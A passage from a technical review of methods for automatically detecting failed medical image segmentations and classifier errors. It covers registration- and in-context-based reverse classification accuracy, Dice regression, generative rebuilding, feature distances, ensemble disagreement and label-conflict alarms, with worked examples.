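The joint probability of a scan x and its predicted mask y is the product of P(x), which is low for an unusual scan, and P(y|x), which is low when the mask doesn't fit the scan. A failure detector should ideally respond only to P(y|x). A shape score instead estimates P(y), which doesn't depend on the scan. Several methods that use both the scan and the mask are also partly sensitive to P(x), so they may flag images from a new scanner even if the masks are fine.

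### Transferring the mask to scans with known masks

*Reverse classification accuracy* (RCA) treats the predicted mask as if it were correct and uses it to find the same organ in other scans, for which reference masks already exist. If the prediction is good, this should work for at least some of them. Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues (2025), in *ConfIC-RCA*, credit the method to a 2017 paper by Valindria and colleagues. The classic version has four steps:

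1. Deform the new scan until it lines up with a reference scan (*registration*).
2. Apply the same deformation to the predicted mask, which moves it into the reference scan.
3. Compute the Dice score between the moved mask and the reference mask.
4. Repeat this for every reference scan and keep the highest score.

The estimated quality is therefore

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \text{Dice}(S_k, R_k),$$

where S_k is the predicted mask after its transfer to reference scan k, and R_k is the reference mask of that scan. Taking the highest score allows for differences between patients, since a correct mask may transfer well only to people with similar anatomy. The mask on the bowel should land on bowel in every reference scan and score close to zero.

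Even a perfect mask scores below 1, because registration can't match two people's anatomy exactly. Cosarinsky and colleagues note that RCA tends to underestimate quality. The raw score is therefore safer for sorting cases than for predicting the Dice score.

Registration programs search for a good deformation step by step and can end with a wrong one. The score then reflects the poor alignment as well as the mask. This should usually lower the score, because a correct mask ends up next to the organ instead of on it. Scans from a new type of scanner may align badly with all the reference scans and cause a run of false alarms.

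A failed registration can also hide an error. Suppose the pancreas mask is five centimetres too low, and one registration is off by five centimetres in the opposite direction. The mask then lands on the pancreas in that reference scan. Since RCA keeps only the highest score, one such coincidence is enough to pass the mask, and a larger reference set makes one more likely. Joham and colleagues warn that registration can fail silently, although the method did well in their prostate and hippocampus tests. A sensible precaution is to compare each deformed scan with its reference scan and discard pairs that still don't match.

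The classic version took about a minute per image in tests by Cosarinsky and colleagues. The reference scans and their masks must also be available wherever the detector runs, which may be difficult if they come from another hospital's patients.

ConfIC-RCA replaces registration with an *in-context* segmentation network, which takes an example image with its mask and marks the same structure in another image without further training. Here the only example is the new scan with its predicted mask. Cosarinsky and colleagues tried two networks. UniverSeg, trained on 53 public medical datasets, took 0.37 seconds per image. SAM 2, a general network for images and video, took 0.70 seconds. It processes the example as the first frame of a video and the reference image as the second.

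The program also chooses its reference images for each case. A ready-made image network converts every image into a list of numbers, and the program picks the reference images whose lists are closest to the new scan's. This way, eight reference images were enough. On ten datasets, the results were similar to registration's and sometimes better. The clearest difference was on microscope images of cell nuclei, which have no common anatomy to align. Registration failed completely there, while the estimates from SAM 2 had a correlation of about 0.76 with the true Dice scores.

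The team produced test masks of varying quality with copies of a small segmentation network saved at different stages of training. A half-trained network may make different errors from a finished one. The team also cut three-dimensional scans into slices and kept only those that contained the organ, so the tests don't cover masks drawn where there is no organ.

An in-context network can introduce errors. If its training included many lung segmentations, it might mark whole lungs in the reference images even when the example mask lacks a third of the lung. The bad mask would then get a high score. An easy test for this is to cut pieces off correct masks and check that the score falls.

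ConfIC-RCA can also give a range for the Dice score instead of a single estimate. It transfers the mask to 32 reference images and takes the 30th and 90th percentiles of the resulting scores, say 0.62 and 0.81. These percentiles are set high because RCA underestimates quality. ConfIC-RCA then uses cases with known Dice scores to calculate how much wider such ranges must be to contain the true score 90% of the time. If each end must move out by 0.06, the final range is 0.56 to 0.87. A hospital with a cut-off of 0.70 could not tell from this range whether the mask's true score is above or below it.

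The 90% guarantee holds only if the cases used for this adjustment come from the same population as the new ones. In the tests, the ranges contained the true score in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset and the transfer method. Cosarinsky and colleagues think the shortfalls came from differences between the two groups of cases, and the ranges reached 90% when both groups came from the same known distribution.

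### Predicting the Dice score from the scan and the mask

A network that predicts the Dice score can take both the scan and the predicted mask as input, and it needs no reference scans once it is in use. Isaksson, Summers and colleagues (2022) built one for prostate MRI in *Quality assurance for automatically generated contours with additional deep learning*. They stacked the scan and the mask so that each position held a brightness value and a label. Prediction took 0.02 seconds per patient.

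The team had 60 scans and 80 automatic masks, all good, with Dice scores between 0.847 and 0.943. A network trained only on these masks could keep its error small by always predicting a score of about 0.9. The team therefore created worse examples during training by pairing scans with masks from other patients and scaling those masks by a random factor between 0.55 and 1.8.

On the 80 real masks, the network's predictions had a mean absolute error of 0.020, while a rule that gives every mask the average Dice score had an error of 0.016. The true scores vary so little that almost any prediction close to the average has a small error, so the network's mean error is hard to judge without this comparison. The network is still more useful than the rule, because its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the true scores and the rule cannot rank masks.

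Since the real masks included no failures, Isaksson and colleagues constructed four kinds, with 80 masks of each:

| Test mask | Mean absolute error of the predicted Dice |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.317 |
| Full: the whole image marked as prostate | 0.182 |
| Random: each voxel marked or unmarked by chance | 0.126 |
| Shifted: the reference mask moved by up to 50% in each direction within the slice | 0.233 |

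The network predicted an average Dice score of 0.317 for empty masks, whose true score is 0. Isaksson and colleagues attribute this error to the lack of training masks with a Dice score of 0, and suggest adding the expected kinds of failure to the training set.

For an alarm, it matters more whether the prediction falls on the right side of a cut-off. The team counted a prediction as wrong if it was above 0.8 when the true score was below 0.75, or below 0.75 when the true score was above 0.8. Only 2 of 480 predictions were wrong across the real masks, the constructed failures and 80 correct reference masks. One of the two was a prediction of 0.81 for a full mask with a true score of 0.11. The 99.6% accuracy is less impressive because half of the test masks were empty, full or random, and simple rules could catch those.

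The shifted masks are the most informative test, since a shape score would pass them all. Only one of the 80 predictions was wrong by the same rule. However, the team had cropped all scans around the centre, where the prostate usually lies, so the network could have learned that a mask far from the centre is bad without using the scan. Two further tests would help rule this out. Shifting the scan and the mask together should leave the prediction unchanged, and replacing the scan with another patient's should lower it.

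Isaksson and colleagues had no separate test set and call their results a proof of concept. They also tried other network designs on the same small dataset, which could make the final design's results look slightly too good.

### Rebuilding the scan from the mask

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesize then Compare*, detect segmentation errors by generating a scan from the predicted mask and comparing it with the real one. They train the generator on reference masks and the matching scans, in competition with a second network that learns to distinguish generated scans from real ones. If the primary system labels a tumour as healthy pancreas, the generator fills that area with healthy tissue, and the difference from the real scan shows where the error is.

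Subtracting one scan from the other would not work well, because a mask contains no information about the original's contrast or brightness, and even a correct mask can lead to a synthetic scan that looks quite different overall. Xia and colleagues therefore trained a comparison network that takes both scans and the mask and outputs a quality estimate. For street photographs, it also outputs a map of likely errors. To get realistic errors for training, they split the training data as Liu and colleagues had done, but into four parts instead of two.

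On street photographs, the predicted quality for one segmentation network had a correlation of 0.65 with the true quality. Without the synthetic image, the same kind of comparison network reached 0.58, and the VAE method of Liu and colleagues, which uses only the mask, reached 0.22. For a second segmentation network, the correlations were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.18. So most of the improvement over the VAE came from giving the detector the photograph, and the synthetic image added much less. Shape is a poor guide to mask quality in street scenes, where small objects come in many forms, so the gap to the VAE would probably be smaller for organs.

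On CT scans of pancreatic tumours, the full method was about as good as the VAE, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.63. Combining the two predictions raised the correlation to 0.68 and reduced the mean error from about 18 Dice points to 15. This suggests that the two methods make partly different errors, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 81 test scans.

The typical error is a false alarm where the generator reproduces part of the image poorly. Xia and colleagues found slightly more false alarms on the street photographs with the synthetic image than without it, and suspect that the generator had reproduced some correctly labelled regions badly. A mask of one organ makes the generator's task harder, because it must generate the rest of the abdomen without labels. Three-dimensional generators are also difficult to train and need a lot of memory.

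### Rebuilding the mask with help from the scan

Marcianò and colleagues rebuild the mask instead and use the scan as a guide. Their program, nnQC, generates a substitute for the missing reference mask, from which it can calculate a Dice score, a boundary distance or any other measure. It works slice by slice:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild correct masks.
2. A *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise gradually, learns to produce the compressed form of a correct mask. It receives a damaged copy of that mask as a starting point.
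3. Two additional inputs guide the diffusion model. One is the slice's relative height in the scan, and the other is a set of image features from UniMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images.
4. For a new case, the diffusion model starts from noise and the predicted mask, removes the noise in 20 steps and passes the result to the autoencoder, which turns it into the substitute mask.

nnQC automatically adjusts image size, orientation and brightness to each dataset, but it still needs a separate model for each organ. In the test on damaged masks where Galati and Zuluaga's autoencoder had done badly, nnQC's estimates of the Dice score were off by 0.12 on average. The average error was 0.16 for an older method that also reads the scan, 0.25 for the VAE and 0.36 for the autoencoder. On four datasets not used to train nnQC, its average error was between 0.08 and 0.13.

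These figures may be too favourable because the diffusion model was trained to repair the same kinds of damage it was tested on. A single procedure produced both the training examples and the test masks by cutting holes, adding stray patches and changing the edges.

Marcianò and colleagues tested nnQC on real segmentation programs, using it to rank three networks, an older registration-based method and the reference masks on three heart datasets. The ranking was correct on one dataset. On each of the other two, it swapped one pair of networks whose true scores did not differ significantly. This supports using nnQC to choose between programs. It is weaker evidence that nnQC can find a single bad mask, because a ranking uses averages over many patients, in which individual errors can cancel out.

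For the liver on MRI, using the slice's height as the only guide raised the correlation with the true Dice score from 0.66 to 0.85, while using image features alone raised it only to 0.72. Using both gave a correlation of 0.80, but reduced the average error from 0.20 with height alone to 0.17. When the team replaced UniMedCLIP with CLIP, a network trained on everyday pictures, the correlation fell to 0.55, below the 0.66 with no guide. On ultrasound images of the heart, the two guides worked better together and cut the average error from 0.27 to 0.05. Because a detector that uses the scan can be worse than one that doesn't, it is worth repeating the test without the scan.

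If the guidance is too weak, a generative method can produce a believable organ that isn't the patient's. In one example, the older image-based method generated a plausible heart mask without the right ventricle. nnQC has trouble with several organs in one mask, and Marcianò and colleagues left out tumours and blood vessels because their shapes vary too much. The slice's relative height can also mislead the model if a scan covers only part of the usual region. A slice halfway through a full abdominal scan shows a different part of the body from a slice halfway through a scan that starts at the kidneys.

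*Representation learning for medical image segmentation quality* (Marciano, 2026) describes GRACE, a program that looks up anatomically similar cases and uses them to guide the correction of a mask. This lets one model cover ten organs without separate models.

### Learning which masks fit which scans

A detector can also estimate how probable a mask is for a given scan without rebuilding anything. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2024), in *Anomaly detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching*, train a network to estimate the gradient

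$$\nabla_y \log P(y\,|\,x),$$

which is the direction in which a small change to the mask would increase its probability fastest, and how fast. Near a typical mask this gradient should be small. A mask that doesn't fit the scan should have a large one, because a small correction would make it much more probable.

A gradient requires values that can change gradually, but a pixel either belongs to a structure or doesn't. Mahmood and colleagues therefore replace each label with proportions, such as 0.9 organ and 0.1 background, and add noise that moves the proportions closer to equal. They train a network to estimate the noise from the image and the noisy mask, at several noise levels. After training, the gradient sizes at these levels form a short list of numbers for each image and its mask. They then fit a set of overlapping bell curves to the lists from correct cases. A new case is suspicious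 if its list is improbable under these curves.

The segmentation test used everyday photographs. Mahmood and colleagues ranked 1,449 of them by suspicion and examined the top 50, where the ranking was strongly related to the true Dice score. Most of the examples they show are masks that were nearly empty or lacked large parts of an object. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover failures further down the list or medical scans, where the errors may be subtler. Training took up to a day on a professional graphics card.

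Marciano applies a similar idea to groups of patients. A measure called MID compares the joint distribution of image features and masks, P(x, y), in a new group with that in a reference group. It can rank segmentation programs and detect a change in the data, but it doesn't flag individual patients. Because MID depends on the images as well as the masks, a new scanner might also change it even if the masks remain good.

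### Comparing the marked region with a reference set

Joham and colleagues avoid training altogether by using DINOv3, a network that learned general image features from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. They keep it frozen, meaning that they don't change its weights, and calculate the score as follows:

1. Take every horizontal slice in which the predicted mask covers more than 10 pixels, and draw the mask on it as a semi-transparent orange layer.
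2. Pass the slice through DINOv3, which divides it into small square patches and returns a list of features for each.
3. Average the features of the patches, weighting each patch by how much of it the mask covers. Patches outside the mask have no weight.
4. Average the slices, weighting each by the area of its mask, and rescale the resulting list to a standard length.
5. Compute its Mahalanobis distance from the reference set, which consists of scans with expert masks processed in the same way.

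DINOv3 also returns a single summary of each slice. Using it would simplify steps 2 and 3, but the summary mostly describes where the scan was made, because the prostate takes up only a small part of the slice, while the receiver coil and magnet strength affect the appearance of the whole slice. The summary therefore measures P(x) in the formula at the start of the section.

The prostate tests support this explanation. The team measured how far each version was from a perfect ranking of the cases within a hospital, so lower scores are better and 0 is perfect. The summary of the plain slice scored 7.3, and drawing the mask on the slice did not help (7.7). Weighting the patches by the mask lowered the score to 4.0, and adding the orange layer to the weighting lowered it to 3.0. For the hippocampus, where scans from the two test sites look much alike, the plain summary already scored 2.9, and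 the full method improved this only to 2.2. Networks trained on medical images had no consistent advantage over DINOv3.

Weighting removes the background but not the scanner's effect on the organ, so a correct mask on an unusual scan may still be far from the reference set. The method can also overlook missing parts of the organ. If the primary system leaves out the top third of a prostate, the mask is empty in those slices and step 1 skips them, while the remaining slices may look normal. A completely empty mask leaves no slices to score. Also checking the mask's volume or height would catch many of these cases.

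The reference set is also small for this method. Thirty prostates are already few for 6 shape features, and here they have to determine a covariance matrix for the 768 features that this version of DINOv3 returns. That matrix has about 295,000 separate numbers, so the distance must depend much more heavily on shrinkage than the shape score does. A hospital needs only the average and the covariance matrix to run the detector, so no patient scans have to leave the site that built it.

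### What each method needs

The times below come from different computers and image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful. All the methods need reference masks at some stage.

| Method | Reference images needed in use | Labels needed to build it | Training | Registration | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA with registration | Yes, with masks | Reference masks | None | Yes | About 1 minute per image |
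| RCA with an in-context network | Yes, with masks; 8 were enough for a single estimate | Reference masks; for a range, also predicted masks with known Dice scores | None beyond the ready-made network | No | 0.37 to 0.70 seconds per image |
| Quality regression | No | Good and bad masks with known Dice scores | One network | No | 0.02 seconds per scan |
| Rebuilding the scan | No | Reference masks and predicted masks with known errors | A generator and a comparison network | No | One pass through each network |
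| Gradient of the mask's probability | No | Reference masks | One network, up to a day | No | One pass per noise level |
| Diffusion (nnQC) | No | Reference masks, which the program damages itself | An autoencoder and a diffusion model for each organ | No | About 0.4 seconds per sample |
| Mask drawn on the image (DINOv3) | No, only their average and covariance | Reference masks | None beyond the ready-made network | No | One pass per slice |

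## Using disagreement between models and the primary model's internal signals

Shape scores and image comparisons judge a mask after the primary system has finished. A hospital that can open the primary system, or run other programs for the same task, can also look at how the mask came about. Starting closest to the primary system, it can use:

- the entropy of the network's own output
- the distance of its internal features from those of the training scans
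- the variation between repeated runs with dropout
- the disagreement between copies trained on different parts of the data
- the disagreement with separately developed software

Signals from the primary model or close variants of it are usually easy to obtain, but they tend to share its faults. A network that labels a loop of bowel as pancreas will probably do so again with a few of its connections switched off, whereas a model built by another team may not.

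### From voxel entropy to one score per case

Entropy gives a value for every voxel, but an alarm needs one number per case. The simplest option is to average over the whole scan. This penalises large organs because they have longer edges, and edges are uncertain even in good masks.

If a reviewer starts with the masks that have the highest entropy averaged over the whole scan, a good mask of a large organ can come before a bad mask of a small one. For example, an invented scan of 8 million voxels contains two cube-shaped organs, 60 and 20 voxels wide. When both masks are good, only their outermost layer of voxels is uncertain, with an entropy of 0.8. That layer has 20,888 voxels in the large organ and 2,168 in the small one, so the averages over the scan are 0.0021 and 0.0002. If the small mask is instead little more than a guess, with an entropy of 0.8 in all 8,000 voxels, its average rises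 only to 0.0008, which is still below the large mask's average.

Averaging only over the voxels inside the mask reverses the bias. The two good masks then score 0.08 and 0.22, with the small organ scoring higher because it is largely edge. The guess scores 0.8, so this average at least ranks it worst of the three. Setting a separate cut-off for each organ would remove much of the remaining size effect.

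Another option is to average over a band along the edge, which makes masks of different sizes more comparable but ignores most of the interior. Hémon and colleagues compared both averages for their two networks on CT and MRI scans from outside the training data. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a random failure gets a worse score than a random good result, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On CT, average entropy inside the mask had an AUROC of 0.83 for one network and 0.73 for the other, compared with 0.64 and 0.55 in a band of two voxels on either side of the edge. On MRI, the AUROC for the band was only 0.40 for one network, so failed structures usually had less uncertain edges than good ones.

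### Distance between internal features

A segmentation network first condenses a scan into a list of features and then expands these into a mask. If the features are unlike any that occurred in training, there is little reason to trust the mask. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, turned this idea into a detector that works with an already trained network:

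1. Cut the scan into overlapping patches, as the segmentation network does, and take the features from the end of the encoder, the half that condenses the scan.
2. Average neighbouring features in blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 until fewer than 10,000 numbers remain.
3. Compute the average and covariance over all training patches, and then the Mahalanobis distance of each new patch.
4. Give every voxel the distance of its patch, combine overlapping patches with more weight on their centres, and average over the scan.

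The alarm goes off above the value that covers 95% of the training scans.

The team trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that configures itself for each dataset, on 160 chest CT scans of Covid-19 patients. They then tested whether the detector could distinguish 39 more scans from the same source from 70 scans in two other collections. Its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.75 for dropout and 0.61 for the network's output probability. The detector failed to flag 4% of the scans from the other collections, compared with 79% for dropout.

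These figures measure how well the detector recognizes unfamiliar scans, even though such scans may have good masks. González and colleagues found that it flagged some unfamiliar scans whose obvious lesions the network had segmented well. It also missed bad masks on familiar scans when the lesions were small or unlike those in training. In a test on 100 patients from their own hospital, the masks were significantly worse for the 50 without Covid-19, but the detector flagged both groups about equally.

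Performance depends on which layer the features come from. Features from the middle of the network gave the AUROC of 0.96, while those from the last block performed at chance. The cut-off also may not carry over to another network. With HighResNet, which has no separate encoder, the best layer still reached an AUROC of 0.94, but the reported error rates imply that the detector also flagged about 94% of the familiar test scans.

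*Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses feature distances to look for poor liver masks instead of unfamiliar scans. It counts a mask as poor if its Dice score is below 0.95, or below 0.80 for one network that almost never reached 0.95.

The Mahalanobis distance was useless without feature reduction. The inverse covariance matrix was 75.5 GB, which suggests roughly 100,000 features per scan, and there were only 337 training scans. With so few scans, the estimated variance is effectively zero in most directions. Any new scan deviates slightly in those directions, and dividing by a near-zero variance makes the distance enormous. The average distance was about 1,200 for training scans, 1.47 billion for test scans with good masks and 1.52 billion for those with poor masks.

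The team tried two remedies. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) keeps only the combinations of features that vary most between training scans, which makes the covariance matrix small enough to estimate. The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance to the k-th closest training scan, so it needs no covariance matrix. It also works better when the training scans form several separate groups, for example from different hospitals. The table gives the AUROC for finding poor masks. Swin UNETR is another type of segmentation network.

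| Test scans and network | Poor masks | Mahalanobis, all features | Mahalanobis, block averages | Mahalanobis, PCA | Nearest neighbour, best version | Output probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, MD Anderson, Swin UNETR | 14 of 27 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MRI, Houston Methodist, Swin UNETR | 7 of 352 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| MRI, Houston Methodist, nnU-Net | 349 of 352 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
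| CT, mostly MD Anderson, nnU-Net | 22 of 248 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The highest values, 0.96 and 0.98 in the third row, depend on where only three good masks fall in the ranking. Over all 352 scans, the two scores that produced these values correlated only weakly with Dice (−0.20 and −0.27). Woodland and colleagues also report the best of many settings on the test scans, which favours the methods with the most settings to try. Still, PCA improved on the full set of features for all four networks, and the gain on MRI was large. On CT, the best feature distance used a non-linear alternative to PCA and reached only 0.68, less than the network's own output probability.

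On the MD Anderson MRI scans, six images had especially large distances, although their Dice scores varied widely. All six came from one patient with a large tumour and missing liver segments, so the detector had flagged an unusual patient, whether or not the mask was wrong.

The nearest-neighbour method took about 7 seconds for 352 scans, while the full Mahalanobis calculation took more than an hour. However, unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it requires the hospital to store the features of every training scan, which raises privacy questions.

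Both distance methods learn only from familiar scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, also train their detector on examples of scans it should reject. The detector cuts four cubes from each scan around the predicted tumours and averages the network's features over each cube, which gives 1,488 numbers per cube. A *random forest*, 1,000 decision trees that vote, then classifies each cube as familiar or unfamiliar, and the detector averages the results across the scan's cubes.

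They tested it with 140 lung cancer scans and 1,916 scans of other kinds. It recognized kidney cancer scans and healthy abdomens almost perfectly, which matters if a hospital's computer system sends a scan to the wrong program. Chest scans without lung cancer were harder to recognize, with an AUROC of 0.958 for patients with blood clots in the lungs and 0.933 for patients who had tested negative for Covid-19. The Mahalanobis distance on the same network's features had AUROCs of 0.873 and 0.845 for these two groups.

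Part of this advantage came from training on the same kinds of scan. When the team tested on each collection after leaving it out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.912 and 0.910. With a cut-off that passes 95% of the lung cancer scans, the detector would then miss 26% of the scans with blood clots and 43% of the Covid-negative scans. Each kind of scan also came from a different public collection, so the forest may have learned differences between hospitals as well as between diseases. The study did not test whether the detector can find a bad tumour mask in a patient with lung cancer.

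### Repeated runs and retrained copies

Running a network several times with dropout requires no extra training if the network already has dropout layers. Woodland and colleagues trained a separate Swin UNETR with dropout and ran it five times per scan. On the 27 MD Anderson scans, the variation between runs separated good and poor masks perfectly. They suggest that dropout suits large, easily identifiable organs.

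Dropout did much worse on lung lesions, which are small and scattered. When González and colleagues added artefacts to familiar chest scans or stretched and rotated them, dropout reached an AUROC of only 0.22 and 0.23. This means the altered scans usually had lower uncertainty than the originals, although their masks were worse. The reason may be that uncertainty is averaged over the whole scan. If the network finds fewer lesions in a damaged scan, there are fewer uncertain edges and the average falls.

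Copies of a network trained on different data learn somewhat different things. In five-fold cross-validation, a team splits its data into five parts and trains five copies, each without one part. Many teams already do this to estimate accuracy, so the copies may already exist. Any two copies still share three quarters of their training data and will make some of the same errors.

Hémon and colleagues used five such copies of each of their two networks. One network is fully three-dimensional, while the other, called 2.5D, uses five neighbouring slices to segment the middle one. Disagreement at a voxel is the share of copies that do not give the most common label, so it is 0.4 if three copies label the voxel as pancreas and two as stomach. A structure's score is the average disagreement over its predicted mask.

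The team tested the scores on 247 CT and 253 MRI scans that none of the copies had seen. The table gives the AUROC for finding structures with a Dice score below 0.7.

| Signal | CT, 2.5D | CT, 3D | MRI, 2.5D | MRI, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one copy | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Predicted size alone | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement between the 2.5D and 3D networks | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
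| Disagreement between five copies | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Small structures fail more often, so a score could do well just by identifying small structures. To check this, Hémon and colleagues compared only structures of similar volume. The result for size alone then fell to between 0.57 and 0.70, while the result for disagreement between the five copies stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. This is good evidence that disagreement reveals actual errors.

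Reviewing the 20% of structures with the most disagreement would have caught 75% of the 2.5D network's failures and 81% of the 3D network's. A perfect ranking would have caught all of them, because failures made up about 18% and 13% of all structures, respectively, on CT and MRI together. Reviewing 20% is also a lot of work, at about 14 structures per CT scan. The test covered only diagnostic scans, not the lower-quality scans that radiotherapy machines take during treatment.

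Using five copies takes much more computing time. Each copy of the 3D network took about nine days to train on one graphics card, and segmenting a whole-body CT scan took 55 seconds with all five copies instead of 15 with one. Comparing the 2.5D and 3D networks needs only two models and worked nearly as well for the 2.5D network's masks. But different designs can still make the same mistake. In one chest scan, both networks numbered the ribs and vertebrae one level off.

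### Comparing whole masks

The simplest way to use several models is to compare their finished masks. This works even with commercial software that returns nothing else. *Pairwise Dice* is the average Dice score over all pairs of masks. With M masks A₁ to A_M,

$$\text{Pairwise Dice} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{Dice}(A_i,A_j).$$

Suppose three programs segment the same hippocampus. Mask A has 3,000 voxels, B has 2,800, and C, which lacks the front third, has 2,100. A and B share 2,600 voxels, A and C share 2,000, and B and C share 1,900. The three Dice scores are

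- A and B: 2 × 2,600 / 5,800 = 0.90
- A and C: 2 × 2,000 / 5,100 = 0.78
- B and C: 2 × 1,900 / 4,900 = 0.78

and their average is 0.82. If good cases usually score above 0.88, this one deserves a look.

The average does not show which mask is wrong. C agrees least with the others here, but if A and B had both missed the front third, the outlier would be the correct mask. Pairwise Dice avoids the bias against large organs because each score is relative to the size of the two masks. Small structures still score lower for the same shift, so each structure needs its own cut-off. In the benchmark by Zenk and colleagues, pairwise Dice was the most robust method compared.

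Kofler, Ezhov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust, Primitive, and Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Segmentation Ensembles*, use a related procedure that sets its own cut-offs without reference masks. They first merge all the masks of a scan into one, for instance by majority vote, and compute the Dice score between each program's mask and the merged one. For each program, the alarm then goes off if this score is below

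$$\text{median} - \alpha \times \text{MAD},$$

where the median is over all scans. The *median absolute deviation* (MAD) is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The number of alarms per scan, summed over the programs, serves as its risk score.

Suppose one program's scores on five scans are 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.70. The median is 0.92, and the distances from it are 0.03, 0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.22, so the MAD is 0.02. With α = 2, the cut-off is 0.88 and the last scan sets off the alarm. If the cut-off were instead the mean minus two standard deviations, it would be slightly below 0.70 and the bad scan would pass, because its own score lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

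Kofler and colleagues tested the rule on 68 brain tumour scans with five programs that different teams had developed for a public competition. They applied it to both the Dice score and the Hausdorff distance, so each scan could trigger up to ten alarms. With α = 0.1, the number of alarms correlated at −0.72 with the true Dice score (a table for the same setting gives −0.77). On 46 lung CT scans, the correlation was −0.70 with three networks that had all started from the same trained network, so even modest differences between models can be useful.

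Raising α reduces the workload. At α = 0.1, only 9 of the 68 brain scans had no alarm, compared with 23 at α = 1 and 37 at α = 3. The correlation with Dice weakened only slightly, to −0.65 at α = 3, so a busy department could raise α and still keep most of the ranking.

Because the cut-offs are relative, the rule depends on most scans being good. If a new scanner degrades every scan in a batch, the median falls too, and the rule raises about as many alarms as before. Calculating the median and MAD from earlier scans that someone has checked would avoid this. Separate cut-offs for each program are still useful, because separately developed programs may follow different drawing conventions. If one program always includes slightly more tissue, its cut-off is based on its own lower median, so this difference doesn't set off constant alarms.

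### Missing structures and empty masks

The rankings by Hémon and colleagues excluded structures that a network had missed entirely, because uncertainty can't be averaged over zero voxels. Averaging over the whole scan would give a value, but a low one, since a missed organ has no uncertain edge. A feature distance can also be computed, but it will be normal for an ordinary scan even if the mask is empty.

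Other copies of the model, or other programs, can help if at least one of them finds the structure. The average disagreement should then cover every voxel that any copy marked, not just those in the final mask. If two of five copies find the pancreas in the same place and three miss it, the disagreement throughout that region is 0.4, which is high. If all five miss it, there are no marked voxels to average over.

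A check for presence and volume covers that case and needs no model:

1. List the structures that the scan should contain. The type of examination gives a first list, and neighbouring organs can confirm it. A scan that shows both the liver and the bladder should include the kidneys.
2. Raise the alarm for every expected structure with no voxels.
3. Raise it also if the volume is below nearly all volumes in the reference set, say below the first percentile. Skip this step if the mask touches the edge of the scan, where the organ may be cut off.
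4. Exempt organs that a surgeon has removed, if the patient's record is available.

The third step is for masks that are almost empty. If the network marks only 40 voxels of a pancreas and all the copies agree on them, only the volume reveals the failure.

Tumours are harder, because an empty mask is correct for a patient who has no tumour. In the study by Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, the network marked no tumour in roughly one in ten of the unfamiliar scans, so the detector had nowhere to place its cubes. They suggest treating an empty mask as a warning. That makes sense for patients with a confirmed tumour, but in a screening programme it would send most healthy people's scans to a radiologist.

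Pairwise Dice has the same difficulty. For two empty masks, the formula gives 0/0, and the programmer must decide how to handle it. If it counts as perfect agreement, a case in which every model missed the tumour gets the best possible score. Kofler and colleagues instead raise an alarm for undefined values, which is safer when every patient should have a tumour.

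## Checking a classifier that outputs only a label

A medical image classifier may return only a label. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes an early Siemens prototype that looks for bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage) on CT. The prototype returns a single image marked either "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed", the latter meaning it found none. A radiologist who gets "processing completed" can't tell whether the scan was easy to classify or the prototype came close to reporting a bleed.

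A label has no volume, shape or position to check, so a second detector must use the scan to identify doubtful "no haemorrhage" results. It can score how unusual the scan is, measure some of the anatomy, or run other classifiers for the same disease.

### Flagging conflict instead of abnormality

A detector of abnormal scans flags sick patients, but the classifier may have labelled most of them correctly. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a haemorrhage. The classifier finds 16 of them, misses 4 and wrongly reports a haemorrhage in 2 healthy patients. A perfect abnormality detector gives only the 20 sick patients a high score. If every high score triggers a review, a radiologist rechecks 16 correct results to find the 4 missed haemorrhages and does not recheck the 2 false positives.

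The alarm should instead depend on whether the score and the label conflict:

| Label | Normal score | Abnormal score |
|---|---|---|
| "No haemorrhage" | No alarm | Alarm: possible missed haemorrhage |
| "Haemorrhage" | Alarm: possible false positive | No alarm |

With this rule, the same perfect detector flags exactly the 6 errors.

A scan can also be abnormal for a reason that the classifier isn't meant to report. If a patient has a brain tumour and no bleeding, "no haemorrhage" is the correct label, but a general abnormality score would conflict with it. Flagging that scan may still help the radiologist, but the classifier made no mistake. The rule works best if the score and the label cover the same diseases.

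A conflict also doesn't show which side is wrong. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) applies the rule to written reports, using an image classifier's scores for nine findings. A high score for effusion (fluid around the lungs) conflicts with a report that says "no effusion", and a low score conflicts with a report that says there is one. The test counts a flagged conflict as correct even if the report was right and the classifier wrong. A good result therefore means that the program compares scores with reports accurately, but not necessarily that it catches wrong reports.

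### An image normality score trained on healthy scans

The most general design needs no examples of disease. It assumes that a network trained only on healthy scans will be bad at rebuilding diseased tissue:

1. Collect healthy scans, preferably from the same scanners and kinds of patient as in use.
2. Train an autoencoder to compress these scans and rebuild them.
3. Rebuild each new scan and average the squared difference in brightness over its n pixels, $A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, where x̂ is the rebuilt scan.
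4. Choose a cut-off, such as the value that 95% of healthy scans outside the training set stay below.
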